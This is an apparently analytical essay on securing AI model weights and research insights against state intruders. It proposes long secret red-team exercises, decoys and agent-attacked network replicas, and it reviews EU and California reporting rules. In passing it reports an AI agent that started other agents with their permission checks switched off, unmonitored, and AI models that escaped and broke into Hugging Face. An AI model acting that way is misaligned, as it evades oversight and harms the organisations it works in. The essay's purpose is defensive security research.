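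The protections are meant to resist criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted campaigns by states. They aren't meant to resist states that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle weights. They therefore don't cover a patient intruder. Even if Anthropic fully meets its standard, we would learn little about whether its boundaries would stop a state or only delay it.

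According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that no leading AI developer, including Anthropic, could yet resist states that combine several unknown software flaws. The report lists ten controls on model weights, including segmentation and egress limits, but the public version withholds the caveats on six of them and doesn't identify which six. Anthropic has good reason not to publish its weaknesses, but readers therefore can't tell whether its segmentation has any.

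Some people doubt the more modest claim as well. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to those companies' business and reputation. The argument relies on inferences about security in the data centres Anthropic uses, not on a test, so it is weak evidence that a theft would succeed. It does point to a gap in egress limits, which can't stop somebody with access to the building from removing a drive.

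Anthropic has also been exploring full isolation. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) said in May that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security to find out how much the security would slow its staff. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", though it did little work on the corresponding physical security.

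Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of one such project from May to September so it could concentrate on more general security improvements (*Previous goals*, 2026). The delay was probably sensible, since CISA's red teams got through most boundaries using ordinary weaknesses.

The timing is a bigger concern. Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues designed their network for a laboratory at about that stage, but they hope to make it possible to build by 2028 or 2029. If both dates are right, at least one laboratory could need the design a year or more before anyone can build it.

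### Do compartments cost too much?

Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, so compartments can slow them down even if everyone follows the rules willingly. The measures Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list for the highest security level would also change how people live, with bans on remote work, travel restrictions and possibly on-site housing. They also want nobody to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which they admit is particularly difficult in AI research.

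Both the experts who wanted strong security and those who worried about its cost generally accepted that it was needed against the strongest attackers and would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

Whether compartments are worth the delay they cause depends on how far behind they leave an intruder. Suppose, as a rough example, that they slow a laboratory's research by 20 percent, so that it loses 2.4 months of progress each year. Without them, a state that reads everything stays level with the laboratory. If compartments would leave that state six months behind, the laboratory might well accept the delay. But the delay isn't worth it if enough still leaks through conversations and shared code that the state is only one month behind.

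The laboratory also falls behind competitors that don't steal and haven't slowed themselves down, which is a reason for laboratories to adopt strict measures together. In its 2026 scaling policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't unconditionally commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't.

The other half of the objection is that forgotten exceptions gradually weaken compartments. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as unfinished work.

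Automation can keep applying an old exception after everyone has forgotten it. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which outdated instructions led an AI agent on a sensitive cluster to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and staff found out only because one deleted a large number of jobs. An intruder careful not to break anything could have used the same gap for much longer.

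Defenders of compartments can answer much of this by applying the strictest rules to very little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the first two levels cost little, and that a company could reasonably aim to protect its weights at the fourth level but its insights only at the second. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar compromise by letting researchers experiment fairly freely outside the weight enclaves. The compromise protects the weights well, but it leaves the insights in the part of the network where people have the most freedom.

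Teams can also share conclusions without sharing their methods, as in Dr. Chen's case. She gets what she needs if she knows what to ask for. But a researcher who has never heard of the recipe can't request a summary of it, so this approach helps planned work more than chance discoveries.

Exceptions are easier to control if they expire automatically, as Anthropic's permissions to access weights do. If a laboratory grants ten exceptions a month and never closes them, it has 240 after two years. If each lasts 30 days, only about ten are open at any time. A patient intruder still gets 240 chances over two years, but each is brief. Staff can also realistically review ten open exceptions, but not 240.

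AI could eventually reduce the burden of compartments too. If AI agents do most of the work inside a compartment, fewer people need to know what is in it, and fewer can disclose it. But the laboratory then has to protect the agents' accounts and records as carefully as its staff's.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much compartments slow AI research, and the 20 percent above is only an illustration. Anthropic's prototypes could provide a better number, at least for isolated networks, but the company's October update doesn't include one.

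## What would an AI lab have to observe to settle the question?

A lab that accepts slower research in exchange for network segmentation will want to know whether segmentation contains intruders or only delays them. It can find out, at least roughly, by having testers attack a network for long enough, because the two possibilities would lead to different results.

| What the laboratory measures | If segmentation only slows intruders | If segmentation stops most of them |
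|---|---|---|
| Test attacks that reach the weights | Many more after twelve months than after three | Few, with success levelling off the longer a stay lasts |
| Detection | Rare at each crossing | Most intruders evicted after one or two crossings |
| How testers cross | The same few shared systems explain most crossings | No single login or server opens more than one or two boundaries |
| Research notes taken | From more and more compartments | Only from the compartments the testers entered |
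| Result that should change this side's mind | Testers who are still inside and still trying gain nothing new in the second half of the year | Testers often reach the weights after month six, or hold notes from compartments they never entered |

Success levels off only within a single stay, because an intruder who comes back gets a new chance. Take the earlier example with four boundaries, 30 days on average to cross each, and an intruder who returns at once after every eviction:

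| Average time to eviction | Reaches the asset within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never evicted | 35% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 90 days | 24% | 59% | 89% |
| 10 days | 3% | 6% | 13% |

These figures help explain why three-month tests have settled so little. A three-month attack will probably fail on either of the last two networks, so a failure does little to distinguish them. A twelve-month attack is nearly eight times as likely to fail on the 10-day network as on the 90-day one. Three independent twelve-month failures would favour the 10-day network by more than 400 to 1, while three failures at three months would favour it by only about 2 to 1.

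### The exercise that would decide it

The laboratory starts by giving the testers the laptop and account of an ordinary employee. It should pick the employee at random, because some employees' machines lead much further into the network than others'. The testers then have six to twelve months to reach the weights and the research notes. A small control group knows about the exercise, but the security staff don't.

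The testers look for a decoy instead of real weights. The decoy is a file of random numbers with the same size, encryption and access rules as a real model. At an egress limit of 1 megabit per second, a 2-terabyte decoy would take 185 days to copy, so testers with six months couldn't finish even if they reached it on the first day. The lab would have to run the exercise longer or measure how much of the decoy they copied.

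The decoy must not have any alarms that the real weights lack, or the exercise will overstate how well the lab detects intruders. It also has to sit in an enclave that people use for everyday work, because intruders get in through the sessions and exceptions that this work creates. A lab that doesn't want testers near its real weights could build a second enclave to the same design, but if nobody used it, it would have few of those sessions and exceptions.

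To test whether segmentation protects algorithmic insights, the laboratory puts marked research notes in several compartments. Each note contains a detail that appears nowhere else, so testers can prove they read it. The detail is too unimportant to mislead a researcher who relies on the note. If the testers return with a detail from a compartment they never entered, the note leaked even though the boundary held, perhaps through a chat channel, shared code or an AI assistant.

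The testers record the time and route of every crossing between segments, and list every foothold they establish. The security staff record when an alert appeared, when somebody acted on it and when they believed the intruder was gone. The control group can check that belief against the list of footholds.

The testers' own log is essential because the defenders' account may be wrong. During SILENTSHIELD, the unannounced exercise at a federal organisation, CISA's team changed the dates on its files. Investigators trusted those dates and misjudged the timeline of the intrusion.

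After an eviction, the testers try to get back in on their own. If they are still locked out after, say, two months, the control group gives them a new foothold so that the exercise can continue. The laboratory should record these two kinds of return separately, since only the first measures how hard it is to get back in.

Leaving known holes open for a year is risky. CISA promptly reported the unpatched web server it had used, but the organisation took more than two weeks to patch it, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the same flaw. The control group should therefore have any hole that outsiders can reach fixed at once, and let the testers keep the access they already have. Leaving internal holes open for longer gives a better test, but it exposes the laboratory if a real intruder is already inside.

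### Who already runs long, secret tests?

The US military has done this for over a decade. In fiscal year 2014, three commands approved standing rules that let red teams attack their networks year-round, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. A year later, DOT&E reported that one of these teams had helped Pacific Command find and fix critical flaws that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. In *Cybersecurity*, DOT&E called such long operations "far better" at imitating persistent state attackers.

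Persistent red-team operations have been difficult to sustain. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* reports that in fiscal 2021, operations at six commands were more "part-time" than persistent because there weren't enough planners and operators. The office also compared its red teams with what intelligence agencies knew of advanced attackers and found that too little time on the network was among the most frequent gaps. Ordinary exercises lasted one or two weeks.

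The public results are mixed. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal 2023, says a persistent adversary is "highly likely" to get through any outer defence given enough time, and that red teams were generally successful once inside. But it also mentions well-defended enclaves that had been through several rounds of testing and improvement. Two years earlier, DOT&E had found that red teams had difficulty disrupting critical missions where well-trained people actively defended networks built on zero-trust ideas. These findings are encouraging for containment, but the public versions give no success rates, so readers can't tell whether those enclaves stopped the red teams or only delayed them.

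European Union supervisors can require banks and other financial firms to undergo realistic attack tests, under a law that has applied since January 2025 (ECB, 2025). The active attack must last at least 12 weeks (European Commission, 2025). The firm's defenders don't learn of the test until the attack ends, according to TRECCERT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA Is Now in Effect*. Twelve weeks is too short to tell whether segmentation stops an intruder or only delays one, but the rules show that a regulator can impose both secrecy and a minimum length on tests across a whole industry.

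Shorter tests, such as Bishop Fox's, have used decoys too. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get data out, but lets each organisation decide how often to run them. Nobody seems to have published a test with a decoy as large as a leading model.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. DOT&E's *FY20 Cybersecurity* puts large military exercises at $8 million to $18 million each, and the office's cyber assessments at about 3 percent of the yearly exercise budget. Three percent of one large exercise would be $240,000 to $540,000. A strong team working for a year would cost more, but still a small fraction of what it costs to train a leading model. Finding enough skilled testers may be harder, since the Pentagon has struggled to do so for years.

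### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose the testers never reach the decoy. If n independent exercises all fail, the highest success rate that the result allows, at 95 percent confidence, is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Exercises without a success | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

After ten clean exercises, the true success rate could still be about one in four. One team working on one year-long exercise at a time would need 30 years to get the bound below 10 percent. This is consistent with the earlier odds of 400 to 1, because three clean years are enough to distinguish a network that falls 89 percent of the time from one that falls 13 percent of the time, but not to show that the true rate is as low as 13 percent.

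The individual crossings provide more information than the final outcome. Ten exercises might produce 40 cases in which the intruder either crosses a boundary or is evicted first. If the defenders evicted the intruder first in 36 of them, the estimated chance of crossing a boundary before eviction would be about 10 percent, and at most about 21 percent at 95 percent confidence. Even at the higher figure, an intruder would cross four boundaries in one stay only about 0.2 percent of the time. This bound is far tighter than 26 percent, but it depends on the boundaries sharing no weakness. The lab therefore needs the testers' record of how they made each crossing as well as when.

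A clean result also doesn't show that the network would stop attackers who are better than the testers. Robert Behler, then head of DOT&E, suggested that the Pentagon's under-resourced red teams might be giving system owners a false sense of confidence, according to Nextgov's *Cyber red teams find DOD systems tougher to crack* (2019). A lab can guard against this by first giving its testers a network with known weaknesses. If they can't get through that one, their failure on the real network is only weak evidence that it is secure.

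### Why ten tests of one network are not ten independent tests

The formula requires independent exercises, but repeated attacks on one network are not independent because both sides learn from each attempt, as they do when an intruder returns. Two teams trained in the same methods will also tend to miss the same things.

The result of an exercise also depends on the state of the network at the time. Suppose a careless exception opens an easy route to the weights 20 percent of the time, and attackers succeed whenever it is open and fail whenever it is closed. If ten exercises take place at unrelated times, the chance that all ten fail is about 11 percent. If all ten take place in the same week, when the route is unlikely to open or close between exercises, the chance is about 80 percent, so ten failures would be hardly more informative than one.

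Exercises at different laboratories, or at one laboratory years apart, are closer to independent. But they measure an average over several networks or several versions of one, and a laboratory may instead want to know about its network today.

### Thousands of attacks on a copy

AI agents could supply many more attempts. A laboratory would build a replica of its network, with the same rules, accounts and software but no real secrets, and have agents attack it repeatedly. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on the UK institute's hardest range was $168, so 1,000 runs at that price would cost about $168,000. A full laboratory network is much larger than that range, so the actual cost would be higher. If all 1,000 runs failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.3 percent.

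That bound would apply only to the replica and those agents, though. A replica built from the laboratory's records omits anything missing from them, such as a forgotten server or a password in somebody's notes, and CISA's teams relied heavily on such things. It also has no employees to phish and no administrators who log in to the wrong machine, unless the builders simulate them. A mistake in building it, like the misconfigured router on the UK institute's range, can affect every run.

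Runs of the same model also share its blind spots, so a thousand failed attempts by one model are weaker evidence than the formula implies. Using several models and different attack software would strengthen the evidence.

Unlike the live network, a replica lets the laboratory test past configurations. If the laboratory has kept weekly copies of its firewall rules and account permissions for two years, it can rebuild and attack all 104 versions. This would show how often a temporary exception opened a route during that time, and for how long. Neighbouring weeks resemble each other, so the 104 tests are not independent, but they cover a much wider range of configurations than repeated attacks on today's settings.

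Agents on a replica can measure how fast an attacker crosses boundaries (λ), but not how fast the staff evict one (μ), since people can't defend a network a thousand times. The lab would have to measure μ in the live exercise. It should also have human testers attack both the replica and the real network at least once and compare their crossing times. If a boundary takes an hour to cross on the replica but a month on the real network, the replica is inaccurate.

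DOT&E describes a similar plan for some of the older systems that command US nuclear forces, which are hard to test while in use. It is sponsoring a detailed virtual copy, which will be used to try out improved defences only after it has been validated.

The replica needs strong protection of its own. It shows how the lab's defences are laid out, and the agents attacking it may escape, as OpenAI's models did in July.

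### What can a laboratory check this month?

A lab can find some weaknesses without a year-long exercise. The most useful check is probably to list every boundary and ask whether an intruder who controlled the main login system could cross it with that control alone. If the intruder could cross eight out of ten boundaries this way, only two would be real obstacles.

The federal organisation in SILENTSHIELD kept most of its investigation tools in a separate domain and had set up the trust between the two domains correctly. CISA's team still found a likely way in, because both domains relied on the same identity management server, which the team had already compromised. Nextgov reports that DOT&E's testers likewise moved between military networks through trust relationships between commands.

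Exceptions are easy to count, and the laboratory should track how many exceptions staff add and close each month and how old the oldest is. CISA's team added firewall exceptions on a domain controller and later removed them, and the organisation's monitoring detected neither change. A laboratory could test its own monitoring by adding a harmless exception without telling the security staff and timing how long it takes somebody to ask about it.

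A lab could also compare how far back its logs go with how long an intruder might stay. In the BRICKSTORM cases, intruders stayed for more than a year on average. The lab would also need to analyse the data it keeps. The organisation in SILENTSHIELD had captured some critical data, but nobody analysed it because it had moved to long-term storage. Its security tools also deleted quarantined files after 30 days.

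The laboratory can test whether its logs are good enough by asking staff to reconstruct an old intrusion, or an earlier red-team attack for which the testers' notes still exist. If staff can reconstruct only half of a known route, they would probably miss as much of a new intruder's. In SILENTSHIELD, the organisation's own incident report covered the first break-in but didn't adequately document how the red team could spread through the network and keep its access.

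Dube's segmentedness score is a cheap addition for tracking the trend.

Poor results on these checks are more informative than good ones. If one login system gives access across nearly every boundary and the logs go back only two months, the lab can assume that its segmentation only delays a patient intruder, and fix those problems before paying for a long exercise. Good results show only that the obvious weaknesses are absent, so the lab still has reason to run the exercise.

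### What do laboratories have to report?

AI labs publish very little of this. A list of controls, like the one in Anthropic's August risk report, doesn't show how long testers took to get past them. OpenAI came closer when it published dates for its models' escape, their break-in at Hugging Face and the decisive alert, which are the kinds of times the exercise would record. So a company can publish such times without disaster, but OpenAI did so after a real incident that another company already knew about.

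Two sets of rules now cover part of the subject. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security provisions appear in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) binds developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

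| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tests on the network | "Frequent" red-teaming, with no set length or measurements | Not required |
| What the government receives | A report on security measures, without redactions except under national security law | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use of models |
| What the public receives | A summary where necessary, without sensitive details | A framework that covers security for unreleased weights, with redactions |
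| Stolen weights | Report within five days of becoming aware | Report within 15 days, but only if death, injury or catastrophic harm results |

Under the EU code, a company chooses which attackers its security should withstand. It must include non-state outside attackers, described as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It must also consider insiders and "other expected threat actors", so a company that expects attacks from states should include them, but the code doesn't set a standard for resisting states.

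The company must explain to the EU's AI Office how its measures meet the goal it chose, and pass on any available reports from independent security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. For its most capable models on the market, it usually has to update its report at least every six months. The results of a long exercise would fit naturally in that report. But a company could satisfy the wording with several one-week tests a year, which would provide almost no evidence about a patient intruder.

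The EU code counts unauthorised access to model weights in secure storage as a reportable breach, even if nobody is hurt. But under California's SB 53, a company that discovers a government has secretly copied its best model doesn't have to tell anyone unless serious harm follows. Neither rule helps if the company never notices the theft, and neither clearly covers stolen algorithmic insights.

According to the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required outside auditors to check every year from 2030 whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The enacted law doesn't include these audits, but it does forbid large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their published frameworks. If a company committed to year-long exercises in its framework, it couldn't legally misrepresent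 whether it had run them.

### Would publishing the results help attackers?

Publishing these observations could help an attacker. A state could use a list of routes through the network to decide where to start. Even an average can be useful, because an attacker who learns that a laboratory takes 40 days on average to evict intruders knows roughly how long it has.

But the public doesn't need the routes to judge whether segmentation works. A laboratory could publish the number and length of its exercises, how often the testers reached the decoy, how many crossings they usually made before eviction, and what share of evictions were complete. It could give times in broad ranges, and it could wait six months before publishing so that it can first fix what the testers found. A state would learn little from reading that defenders removed the testers after one or two crossings in eight out of ten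 exercises. Poor results are more dangerous to publish, so a laboratory could reasonably take them to a confidential reviewer first.

Governments already publish findings while withholding sensitive details. DOT&E writes a classified report for each command it tests and publishes a general summary. After a simulated attack on an organisation, CISA agrees the advisory with it and leaves out its name. From January 2027, California must publish yearly figures on the safety incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies.

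Leaving out names works less well for AI laboratories because there are so few. The chairs who led drafting of the EU code's safety and security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, so readers could often guess which one a detailed account described. Combined figures would be safer and would also help with the statistics. If ten laboratories each ran three exercises and none reached the weights, the upper bound on the average success rate would be about 9.5 percent, and the exercises would be much closer to independent than 30 attacks on one network. The average could still hide one laboratory with very poor defences, so a reviewer would have to see the separate results.

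Confidential review also carries a risk, because a reviewer who held the details of every laboratory's defences would be an attractive target for the same states. To reduce it, the reviewer could inspect the full records at each laboratory and take away only the figures.

Whoever collects the figures should also know about each exercise before it starts. Otherwise a lab could run five exercises, publish the two that went well and call the others training. The published record would then be as misleading as the public record of real intrusions.
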